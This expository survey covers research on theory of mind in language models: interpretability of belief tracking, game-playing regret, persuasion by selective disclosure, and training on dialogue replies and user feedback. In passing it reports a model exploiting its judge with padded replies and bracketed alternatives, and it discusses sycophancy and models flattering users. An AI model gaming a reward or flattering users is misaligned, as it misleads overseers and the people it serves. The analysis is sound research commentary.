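These results also do not rule out computation specific to beliefs. The interventions targeted heads only at the last token, after the model had read the whole story. To identify a photograph as out of date, a model has to infer when it was taken, but for Alice's belief it has to infer what she could see from where she was. If a network has special machinery for minds, this earlier inference is an obvious place to look for it. The tasks also cover only beliefs about simple facts, and not desires, intentions or beliefs about other beliefs.

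### Understanding minds and understanding hints

A network with a general model of other minds should use it for more than false-belief questions. People need to infer intentions to understand irony and hints, and brain imaging suggests that some regions support both this and theory of mind. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar overlap in language models.

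They first gave 48 models 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other ($r = 0.68$). A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than its grammar and sentence comprehension scores did. These results could still reflect general ability, because more capable models tend to do better on most tests.

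So they also looked inside 20 models for components involved in theory of mind, comparing activity on questions that require it with activity on similar questions that don't. In one story, Nora wants to split 20 euros evenly with Ben, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro and he rejects it. The theory-of-mind question is what Ben thinks Nora was trying to do, and the control question is how much money he ends up with. Other comparisons paired questions about false beliefs with questions about out-of-date records, such as an old bus schedule.

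Tsvilodub and colleagues then selected the units (individual numbers in the activity) that differed most between the two kinds of question, up to 1% of the total, and set them to zero. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of units that had shown the smallest differences:

| | Theory of mind | Pragmatics |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log odds of a correct answer | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Additional fall compared with the control units | 0.06 | 0.07 |

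For a model that starts at 60% correct, a fall of 0.25 is about 6 percentage points, and a fall of 0.06 is about 1.5. The additional effect was statistically credible for both kinds of question, but small. Most of the damage seems to come from switching off that many units of any kind.

As the researchers had predicted, grammar and sentence comprehension didn't clearly get worse. They had also predicted that pragmatics would suffer more than these general language skills, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm that. The units identified with stories about irony and deception should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, yet switching them off did no more harm than switching off the control units. The effect came mainly from the units identified with false beliefs and economic games.

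Switching off those units harmed the models' ability to track where objects are about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. The shared components may therefore do the kind of bookkeeping that Prakash and colleagues described, which would help with almost any story. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for a shared social model suggestive, and I think even that may overstate its strength.

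### How much comes from pretraining

Zhu, Prakash, Sahin and their colleagues all looked inside post-trained models. Tsvilodub and colleagues included base models, but their main results average over base and post-trained models. None of these experiments alone shows that next-word prediction produced the mechanisms.

Prakash and colleagues did compare how often base and instruction-tuned models answered the restaurant stories correctly:

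| Model | Nobody sees anyone: base | Tuned | Story says who can see whom: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 72% | 29% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 95% | 6% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 87% | 96% | 43% | 91% |

The base version of Qwen 2.5 14B already answered most of the simpler questions, so it probably had some way of binding drinks to characters. Post-training more than doubled its score on the harder questions. But the prompt begins with six instructions, and base models are bad at following instructions. The tuned models may have learned to use what one character sees of another, or they may only have learned to follow the instructions. Someone would have to repeat the swaps in the base model to find out which.

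*Mechanist* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It identified attention heads that help answer questions about beliefs in two Pythia models, which had no post-training, and found similar heads in OLMo. In Pythia-1B, these heads became more important over the course of pretraining as the model got better at the questions. Next-word prediction can therefore produce specialised components that help answer some questions about beliefs. But Pythia models of every size stayed at chance on the 192 false-belief passages, so having such heads isn't enough to pass that test.

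### Does a general mechanism model a mind?

If a network answers questions about Alice with the same heads that it uses for photographs and Python lists, one could reasonably deny that it is modelling her mind. Alice's belief about the truck, unlike a photograph, combines with her desires to guide her actions. If she is hungry, it will lead her to drive to Elm Avenue, and she will give it up if a friend tells her that the truck has moved. A mechanism that only detects outdated records does not represent any of this.

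People also seem to process beliefs differently from other representations. One brain region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about misleading photographs, maps or signs, although researchers disagree about how to interpret this. Sahin and colleagues found no comparable specialisation in the attention heads they studied.

A system can still represent something specific with general-purpose parts, just as someone can count votes with the same arithmetic they would use to count apples. If an internal state changes with what Alice has seen and the network uses it to predict what she will do, that state can represent her belief even if the same attention heads also help with Python code.

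I find the second answer more convincing, provided that the network also records whose belief it is. A signal that means only "this record is out of date" isn't enough. Suppose a key is in a drawer when Alice leaves the room. Bob sees someone move it to a shelf, then he leaves too, and someone moves it to a bag. Alice should look in the drawer and Bob on the shelf. Both beliefs are out of date, so the signal alone can't distinguish them. The network also has to keep track of where each person last saw the key.

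The lookbacks show that models can bind information to one of two characters, but Sahin and colleagues' stories have only two possible locations, and the questions cover only one person's belief. They say an important next step is to test stories with more locations, or with different stored values for different people. The three-character restaurant stories suggest that the models studied so far would often fail such a test. Even passing it would show only that a model can represent several characters' beliefs at once. As of October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues knew of no experiment that had altered a model's representation of a partner's belief during a game to see whether the model's moves changed.

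## Predicting a partner's behaviour and adapting to it

Without looking inside a model, researchers can check whether its moves in a game follow from its predictions about its partner. People normally act on such predictions. Someone who has seen an opponent play Rock twenty times in a row will expect Rock again and play Paper. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that we can't assume language models do the same, and that most theory-of-mind tests are misleading because they measure only the prediction.

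### Two measures of the same game

Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by the share of the partner's moves that a model predicts correctly. They measure functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that partner, by regret, which is the reward a model misses by not playing the best possible response:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the model's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward that the best response would have earned. They also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who always plays the best response to the model's predictions. If this player's regret is low and the model's is high, the model isn't using what it can predict.

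One of their games is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different options. If both choose J, the model gets 10 points and its partner 7. If both choose F, the model gets 7 and its partner 10. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Suppose the partner always chooses F, and a model plays these five invented rounds:

| Round | Model's prediction | Partner's move | Model's move | Model's points | Points from following the prediction |
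|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J | F | J | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | F | F | J | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | F | F | F | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | F | F | J | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | F | F | J | 0 | 7 |

The model predicts four of the five moves correctly but keeps choosing J, perhaps because J could earn it 10 points. It earns 7 points out of a possible 35, a regret of 5.6 per round. If it had followed its own predictions, it would have earned 28 points and cut its regret to 1.4 per round.

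Something similar happened when Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a 2023 model, played 100-round games against partners who never changed their move. It predicted 97.3% of the moves correctly. If it had acted on those predictions, it would have lost about 0.2 points per round, but it lost 2.1.

### Near-perfect prediction, near-random play

The partners in Rock, Paper, Scissors were equally simple, and each played only Rock, only Paper or only Scissors. A win earns 1 point and a loss costs 1, so a player who picks at random has an average regret of 1 per round. For comparison, Riemer and colleagues wrote a small program that keeps a table of which moves have scored well.

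| Player | Moves predicted | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 95.6% | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Table-based program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The base models predicted almost as well as the program but played about as badly as random choice. The chat versions of Llama 2 predicted slightly worse and seemed to play slightly better, though the margins of error for their play overlap. Riemer and colleagues think this makes sense because instruction tuning moves a model away from predicting text and towards making decisions.

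The prompt Riemer and colleagues used may explain much of the base models' failure. It listed the earlier rounds and ended with the question of which option "you" choose. A base model simply continues the text, so if the player called "you" has chosen more or less at random so far, the most likely continuation is another random choice. Karvonen's chess network likewise played weakly after random openings, although it could play better. Riemer and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which would require giving the models a record of someone playing well.

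It can't explain why tuned models failed even when they were told their partner's next move. In another experiment, the prompt gave Llama 3 70B Instruct this information, but the researchers had renamed the three moves with letters, so the model had to work out from the rules or the earlier rounds which letter beat which. Even when the prompt also stressed maximising reward, the model's regret was 0.15 per round, almost twice the program's. Regret rose to 1.28, worse than choosing at random, when the earlier rounds were removed, and fell to 0.10 when the rules were removed instead. So the model could repeat what had worked but couldn't reliably apply a table of payoffs, which is a failure of reasoning rather than of understanding its partner.

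DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason, did much better. Its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was 0.07, slightly less than the program's, although it predicted only 64% of its partner's moves. This also shows a limit of the functional measure, because a player can learn that Paper keeps winning without representing the opponent at all. Riemer and colleagues accept that functional theory of mind doesn't require a model of the other agent. When the partner played tit-for-tat, so that its moves depended on the player's own, the DeepSeek model's regret rose to 0.91.

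### Planning what to reveal

Persuasion is harder to learn by repeating whatever worked last time. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game, MindGames, in which a persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows how each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust. The target knows only five of these nine facts. The persuader can't lie, but can choose what to reveal.

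In one game, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target currently favours C. The target dislikes fast development and likes public trust. If the persuader reveals that A slows development and C speeds it up, the target switches to A. If the persuader also reveals that B slows development and raises trust, the target chooses B. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others.

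The target was a program that always chose the best proposal given what it knew, answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. In the Revealed condition, persuaders could see what it knew and valued. In the Hidden condition, they had to ask. Moore and colleagues tested 124 people and several models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, and later tested its successor o3 in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026):

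| Persuader | Success when Revealed | Success when Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | Not reliably above 10% |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

The researchers took 10% as a generous estimate of what random disclosure would achieve. Both models were far better than people at choosing what to say when they were given the target's mental state, but far worse when they had to find it out.

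o1-preview's main problem was that it didn't ask the target questions. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of games, while no model in the 2025 study did so in more than 23%. o1-preview also disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. A hint about asking questions didn't help it, but its success rate rose to 60% when the prompt included an example of a successful game, and to 80% when it had to choose between asking and disclosing on every turn. Each of these figures comes from only 20 games. Models without reasoning training also asked more in these variants but didn't win more often, so they apparently couldn't use the answers. The later o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions per Hidden game, compared with 6.1 for people. But it also disclosed about twice as many facts as people did, and revealing too much makes the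 target choose a different proposal.

The result changed when people, assigned values to act on, replaced the program as the target. In Hidden games, o3 then succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. In these games, o3 averaged only 0.4 questions per game, and the facts it disclosed would have led the program to the persuader's choice in just 2% of them. Human targets were more cooperative than the program. They could volunteer what they cared about and accept the persuader's choice when they lost nothing by it. They almost never chose worse than the program would have, so o3 hadn't simply tricked them into bad decisions.

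Success at persuasion is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out what its listener thinks. The program may also make models look worse than they are, because few real listeners volunteer so little. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this difference from real listeners, or limits in planning and memory, could explain o3's failure.

### Deciding whether to think about minds

*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory of mind into two steps. An agent first decides whether it needs to think about other minds and how deeply, for instance whether to consider only what a partner believes or also what the partner believes about the agent. It then works out those beliefs. An agent can fail at the first step by not thinking about minds when it should, as when a persuader never asks what the target wants, or at the second by reasoning badly.

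False-belief tests mostly examine how well a model reasons about beliefs, because a question like "Where does Sally think the ball is?" already prompts the model to consider her belief. To check this, Wagner and colleagues asked models how many levels of belief were involved in questions from two difficult benchmarks. GPT-3.5 struggled, but GPT-4o was almost always right. The benchmarks are therefore difficult because of the inference they require, and they can't show whether a model would think about beliefs unprompted.

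More mentalising isn't always better. People can often cooperate by following a shared norm, without modelling each other in any depth, and someone who looks for hidden motives in a cooperative partner may wrongly see a threat. A good test should therefore include situations in which thinking about minds is unnecessary. It should also let the model decide whether to think about them, unlike the MindGames variants, which forced o1-preview to choose between asking and disclosing.

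### From beliefs to movement and gaze

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) places two agents in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. One agent knows which box it is and has to help or mislead the other through movement, gaze, facial expression and an occasional spoken exchange. After ten rounds, the box nearest the other agent opens. The experiment is narrower than the title, which suggests that models hold correct beliefs about others and fail to act on them.

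Yan and colleagues ran 200 trials with each of 11 models that process both images and text. The prompt gave each model a structured description of its beliefs and preferences and told it how deeply to reason. When competing, an informed agent that doesn't consider the other agent's beliefs should walk towards the reward and so reveal its location. One that does consider them should lead the other agent to the empty box. Changing how deeply the models were told to reason did not reliably change their behaviour as expected. Most models couldn't point consistently towards either box with their movement and gaze, and even when the signals were clear, the agents receiving them did not follow them.

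PCM-LLM, which combines a language model with a hand-built module for tracking beliefs, succeeded in every condition, so the task is possible. But it isn't a fair comparison for a general-purpose model. The largest of the 11 models had only about 14 billion parameters, and three of them often failed to move their agent towards either box. One model gave clearer signals when the researchers took away its view of the room. Poor control of a body in space may explain much of the failure, so we can learn little from the study about leading models or about beliefs a model has inferred for itself.

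### Where the leading models fail

Newer experiments separate the steps better. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give Sally a particular belief, by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, instead of saying what she believes. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat a group of 40 people. On tasks that involved creating false beliefs, it did about as well at acting as at answering questions about equivalent stories. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about eight times lower when it had to act. GPT-5 can therefore plan with other people's beliefs in mind, at least when it can see everything and the characters do only what it tells them. Like the Revealed condition of MindGames, the task leaves the model little to find out.

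Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested how well GPT-5.4 could work out what an opponent expected. In their version of hide-and-seek, both players repeatedly choose one of two places. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew what each one expected the other player to do. GPT-5.4 read records of past rounds, estimated the opponent's expectation and chose a move. It picked the best move in 66.7% of 54 decisions, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers replaced its estimate with the opponent's true expectation, it picked the best move 96.3% of the time.

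GPT-5.4 could use a correct belief but had difficulty inferring one, whereas Llama 3 made mistakes even when the partner's next move was available to it. In a larger set of games, GPT-5.4's estimates of the opponent's expectation were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. Using the belief is easy here, though, because a player the seeker expects on the left only has to hide on the right.

Less favourable evidence comes from Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, who put teams of agents in a simulated house. Each agent has its own information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information. After each attempt, they asked the agents what their teammates knew. On the hard set, none of seven models completed any task in all three attempts. The single-attempt averages for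 the four models with complete results are more informative:

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues conclude from the hard set that models can say what their partners know but can't act on it. On the standard set, however, both Gemini models did better at completing tasks than at answering belief questions. The hard set was generated using examples of tasks that current models had failed, which lowers completion rates without necessarily making the belief questions harder. The size of the gap between answering belief questions and completing tasks therefore depends heavily on how the researchers chose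 the tasks.

Their examination of 40 failures is more convincing, because 37 involved mistakes about who knew or needed to know something. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the team had to use and could message its partners, but told them only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. It hadn't recognised in time that they needed the information.

### Does text train observers?

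The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the difference between literal and functional theory of mind as part of a wider "knowing-doing gap" in language models. One explanation is that next-word prediction trains a model to predict every player's moves in a transcript but doesn't reward it for winning. The Llama 2 base models closely fit this explanation, since they predicted the partner's moves very well but did not use those predictions to choose their own.

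But text also shows many people responding sensibly to others, and a model has to predict those responses too. A base model may therefore be able to predict a good player's answer to Rock, yet still produce bad moves when it continues a bad player's record. On this view, prediction can teach a model how to choose good moves, but doesn't train it to favour them when it continues a text.

Asking questions is a similar case. Interviews and help forums are full of people asking what someone else knows or wants, so o1-preview must have seen examples. But transcripts can't give a model practice at asking for a fact it needs and doing better as a result, because nobody in a transcript answers the model.

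Weak planning explains some of the older failures, such as Llama 3's trouble with the payoff table. GPT-5's results suggest that later models have largely overcome this weakness in simple settings, but weak planning doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 misjudged what its opponent expected. Small model size doesn't explain the failures in general either, since Qwen2.5 72B scored lower than the 3B version in both roles against one of the more sophisticated opponents in Xie and colleagues' game.

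Better prompts can raise a model's score without improving its understanding of its partner. Sohail and colleagues tested three models in a game where an employee decides whether to work and an employer decides whether to inspect. All three earned more when prompted to predict their opponent's choice before making their own, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4. Yet Gemini's predictions were worse than chance, and DeepSeek's were no better than chance. Players who switched between options more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less predictable.

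The leading models tested in 2026 had all been through post-training, so their results don't show what next-word prediction achieves on its own. Riemer and colleagues tested base models, which have had no post-training, but those models date from 2023 and had only a record of their own poor play to continue. A better test would give a current base model records of a player adapting well to one partner, have it continue as that player with a different partner, and check whether its moves change to suit the new partner.

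## Training models to predict how people respond

Continuing other people's transcripts gives a model practice at predicting what people say back, though not at dealing with a partner. Developers can give it more practice at prediction by training it only on replies. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) compared several ways of doing this. They expected that predicting a speaker's next words would require a model to work out what the speaker intends and believes, and they wanted to find the training signal that best teaches this.

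### Four ways to learn from a reply

Gandhi and colleagues used DailyDialog, a collection of two-person conversations about work, school, leisure and other everyday subjects. The conversations were written to resemble daily life rather than recorded, and average seven or eight turns. The researchers split the 11,118 training conversations at every turn, which produced 76,052 examples, each pairing the conversation so far with the next reply. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model with 3 billion parameters.

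The experiment had four conditions. The reward came either from a judge model or from the log-probability of the real reply, and the model either answered at once or wrote a chain of thought first.

In the two judge conditions, the model wrote 16 candidate replies to each conversation. Another copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct compared each candidate with the real reply and scored whether it had the same meaning and whether it contained all the same information. Reinforcement learning then made the higher-scoring candidates more likely.

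In the other two conditions, training raised the probability the model assigned to the real reply. Without a chain of thought, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Adding a chain of thought is harder, because the dataset contains people's replies but not the thoughts that would help a model predict them.

### Rewarding a thought for the reply it predicts

Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the real reply, and $z$ a chain of thought that the model writes without access to $y$. The probability of the real reply is an average over all the thoughts the model might write:

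$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

This has the same form as the mixture of authors in Andreas's argument, with a written thought in place of the author's hidden state.

No one can add up every possible thought, and Gandhi and colleagues say that maximising the logarithm of this average directly is unstable. They maximise a smaller quantity instead. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality, so

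$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[p(y \mid x, z)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p(y \mid x, z)\right] = L$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over thoughts the model writes for this conversation. $L$ is a lower bound, so the log-probability of the real reply can't fall below it, and training pushes it up.

Suppose a model writes one of two thoughts about a conversation, each half the time. It gives the real reply a probability of 0.4 after the first thought and 0.1 after the second. The reply's overall probability is 0.25, and its logarithm is −1.39. The average of the two separate logarithms, −0.92 and −2.30, is −1.61, and this is the lower bound. If the model learns to write the first thought nine times out of ten, the bound rises to −1.05 and the true log-probability to −0.99.

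A change to the network's weights can affect both how often each thought occurs and how likely the reply is after it. The gradient of $L$, which gives the direction of the training update, therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\nabla \log p(y \mid x, z)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\left(\log p(y \mid x, z) - b\right) \nabla \log p(z \mid x)\right]$$

The first term makes the real reply more likely after the thought the model has just written. The second term makes a thought more likely if it predicted the reply better than the model's other thoughts did. The baseline $b$ is roughly the average over 16 thoughts about the same conversation. In the example, $b$ would be −1.61, so the first thought would score +0.69 and the second −0.69.

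This reward doesn't directly score reasoning about intentions or beliefs. Training will favour thinking about what a speaker wants if that helps the model predict the reply, but it will favour recalling how visits to the doctor usually go if that helps more.

### Likelier replies and better replies

| Training | Log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
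| Fine-tuning on real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with rewarded thoughts | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge, no chain of thought | −4.4 | No wins |
| Judge, with chain of thought | −10.2 | No wins |

The log-probabilities appear to be averages per token. If so, the model typically gave each token of the real reply a probability of about 3% at the start, 18% after fine-tuning and 29% with rewarded thoughts.

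The judge's scores rose steadily during training, to about 1.8 out of 2 with a chain of thought and 1.4 without, while the probability the model gave to the real replies fell. The model had learned to exploit the judge by writing very long replies, repeating what the other speaker had just said, asking needless questions and listing several alternative replies in brackets. Listing alternatives presumably raised the score because a reply that covers several possibilities contains the right information whichever one the person chose. When Gandhi and colleagues added a reward based on length, the model learned other ways to exploit the judge.

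Comparing the conditions on log-probability alone would be unfair, because only some of the models had trained on it. A model could learn to write excellent replies in a few phrasings and still give most real replies a low probability, so the win rates are important. Two people compared the models' replies with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply or declared a tie. The judge-trained models never won.

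The same comparison can't show that thinking helped. If a tie counts as half a win, rewarded thoughts beat plain fine-tuning by only five judgements out of 200, which could easily be chance. The better log-probability is stronger evidence that thinking helped. In one example from Gandhi and colleagues, a mother talks to her sick child. The model with rewarded thoughts had her promise to call the doctor and stay at home, while the fine-tuned model had her suggest that the child go to the doctor. The first reply sounds more like a mother, but a model could have learned it from similar scenes.

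A win rate near 50% means that raters found the model's replies about as fitting as the real ones. The model may still not have predicted what the person said, because many different replies can fit the same conversation.

Other judges may not fail as badly as this one did. It was as small as the model it was scoring, and the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. But even Claude was poor at judging whether a reply matched the speaker's intention, the quality closest to theory of mind. On 50 replies that people had rated, its intention scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.34, so Gandhi and colleagues left intention out of the reward.

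### A dispute partly about data

The training signal that worked was still text prediction. Fine-tuning used the pretraining loss, and the version with thoughts maximised a lower bound on the same log-probability. But every training example ended with one person answering another, whereas most tokens in a pretraining corpus have little to do with how anyone reacts. So part of the dispute over next-word prediction is about which words a model predicts. Someone who thinks ordinary text teaches too little about minds could still expect a lot from training a model to predict replies.

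The experiment doesn't show how much the choice of data contributed. Gandhi and colleagues started from an assistant model because it followed their formatting instructions better than a base model. Assistants learn to be thorough and helpful, which is not how people usually talk in everyday conversation. Some of the improvement from −3.56 to −1.72 may come from unlearning that style. In the run with rewarded thoughts, most of the gain came in the first 100 training steps, which is also consistent with the model mainly learning a manner of speaking. To separate style from social understanding, researchers could test the trained models on false-belief stories, or change what one speaker knows and check whether the predicted reply changes.

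Like static text, DailyDialog contains no reactions to anything the model has written. The model learns how a person replied to somebody else's words, and because people wrote these dialogues as samples of daily life, the speakers are closer to characters than to conversation partners.

### Using a user's next message

Assistants do get such reactions, because users often reply to them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train on these replies without asking anyone for ratings. The method relies on models often being able to correct a response after the user complains.

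Their method has three steps. The model writes a response $y$ to a conversation $x$, and the user sends a follow-up message $o$. The same model then receives the original conversation again, this time with $o$ added as "a future user message". Training compares the probability of each token $y_i$ of the original response with and without this hindsight:

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

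Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before that token. Training makes the token more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for one word. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 originally, and 0.05 with the complaint in its context. With these invented numbers, $A_i$ would be about −2.5, so training would make the model less likely to continue after "YES".

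Here the model learns to respond as it would have if it had already read the complaint, but it isn't rewarded for predicting the complaint. This is closer to functional theory of mind than anything in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, because the training changes the model's own behaviour towards a partner. The model can do better by using clues in the conversation to what this user wants, provided there are such clues and users want different things. If nearly everyone wants the same thing, it only has to acquire a habit, such as giving shorter answers.

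Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. In the main experiment they used a subset that other researchers had selected because the users' messages contained feedback:

| Model and data | Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Instructions followed (IFEval) | Hard maths and coding prompts | Creative writing |
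|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 |

The gains are mostly small, and none of these tests measures whether a model understands its user. The users were also replying to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not to the models in the table, so Qwen learned from complaints about other models' mistakes.

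In a second set of experiments, Qwen did learn from replies to its own messages, but the users were other language models. In one, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly text. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred its summaries to those of the original model more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges, more than 95%. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its style. These effects are large, but Qwen3-8B played both the user and the judge. Apart from the reversal, the simulated user's tastes also never changed, so the model could satisfy them by habit.

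*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) describes a later method that relies more on a model of the particular user. The system keeps a set of hypotheses about the user's preferences and updates them during the conversation. Both copies of the model receive these hypotheses, but only the teacher copy also sees the user's next message. The copy being trained can therefore use the hypotheses to try to predict the teacher's answer.

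### What real users send back

Real users often criticize a model's responses and rarely praise them. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. In about 26.5% of messages, the user tried an earlier request again and included some feedback. In 1.25%, the user expressed approval. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback, presumably because satisfied users had left.

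Jin and colleagues had a model use the criticism to rewrite its unsatisfactory answers, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. They also included a short summary of each user's earlier conversations in training, so that the model could learn what that user would want. In mathematics, where simulated users only pointed out which step looked wrong, average accuracy across four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. For the WildChat experiments, however, they kept the users' messages but had Llama 3.1 8B write new assistant responses, so the users had never read the answers that their feedback was supposed to correct.

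The clearest case of a system learning from real people's reactions to its own messages is a commercial product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model, built on Llama 3.1 and developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The developers trained separate networks to predict how a user would react to a response, for example whether the user would write again within ten minutes or add a thumbs-up. They used these two predictions to help choose which responses the chat model should learn from.

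These networks predict what a real partner will do after the system's own message. Neither DailyDialog nor WildChat lets a model trained on it do this. But the prediction is only a yes or no. A user may write again because they are delighted, confused or in the middle of an argument, and a network can predict that the user will write again without distinguishing between these reasons. The chat model also receives only the selected responses, so it never has to make the prediction itself.

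### Learning to please

A user's reaction shows whether they liked an answer, which can differ from whether the answer was good for them. Suppose someone asks an assistant to check a business plan with an impossible sales forecast. The user may reply angrily if the assistant points out the problem and thank it if it praises the plan. Training on hindsight could make the honest answer less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-up messages may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that their method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

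This problem is known as sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's view even when that view is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training on human preferences can strengthen it. If people tend to favour answers that accept their false premises, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and a language model trained against that reward model will agree more. Training on users' follow-up messages avoids the separate reward model, but those messages come from the same people whose premises may be false, and users can't complain about errors they haven't noticed.

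Better modelling of the partner wouldn't remove this risk. A model that can predict which users will check a claim and which will just be pleased by it can use those more accurate predictions to flatter them. Different parts of the training determine what a model learns to predict about people and how it learns to use those predictions. This distinction matters even more when a model is rewarded for changing what its listener believes, which researchers have also tried.

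### Predicting the next social state

All these methods train models to predict what people say or do, and any representation of their minds is a by-product. Other proposals would have the model predict mental states directly. They are based on the idea of a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change if somebody acts. Robots use world models to predict where objects will move. A social world model would also predict what people will believe, want and do next.

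In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) share Sap and colleagues' worry about reporting bias and add that written stories often give the reader more information than any character has. To address this, they have a language model rewrite a story as a structured record that lists, for each moment, the state of the surroundings, what each person can observe, what each person does, and the mental states behind it. A model then answers questions given both the story and the record.

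Adding the record improved scores in 30 of 35 combinations of model and test. On FANToM, a test about conversations that people join and leave, OpenAI's o1 answered every question correctly for 62% of conversations with the record and 42% without it. There was no clear difference between records written as bulleted lists and as computer code. A model that was worse at answering could write the more useful record. On a reworded version of ToMi, o1 scored 83.5% alone and 94.3% with records written by the weaker o3-mini. Writing down who observed what seems to be a separate skill from drawing conclusions from it.

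Zhou and colleagues then used the record in conversation, with a procedure they call Foresee and Act. An agent drafts something to say. A second model predicts the social state that would follow, including how the other person might interpret the draft. The agent then uses the prediction to revise its draft.

They tested this in 100 simulated conversations from SOTOPIA, where two agents with private goals talk to each other and a model scores how well each achieves its goal. Most combinations of agent and predictor scored higher, by up to 18%, but some scored the same or lower. GPT-4.1 was a much better agent than Llama 4, scoring 6.04 to 4.52 out of 10, but the two were almost equally useful as predictors. The comparison was with agents that used no social world model, so some of the gain may come simply from the chance to revise.

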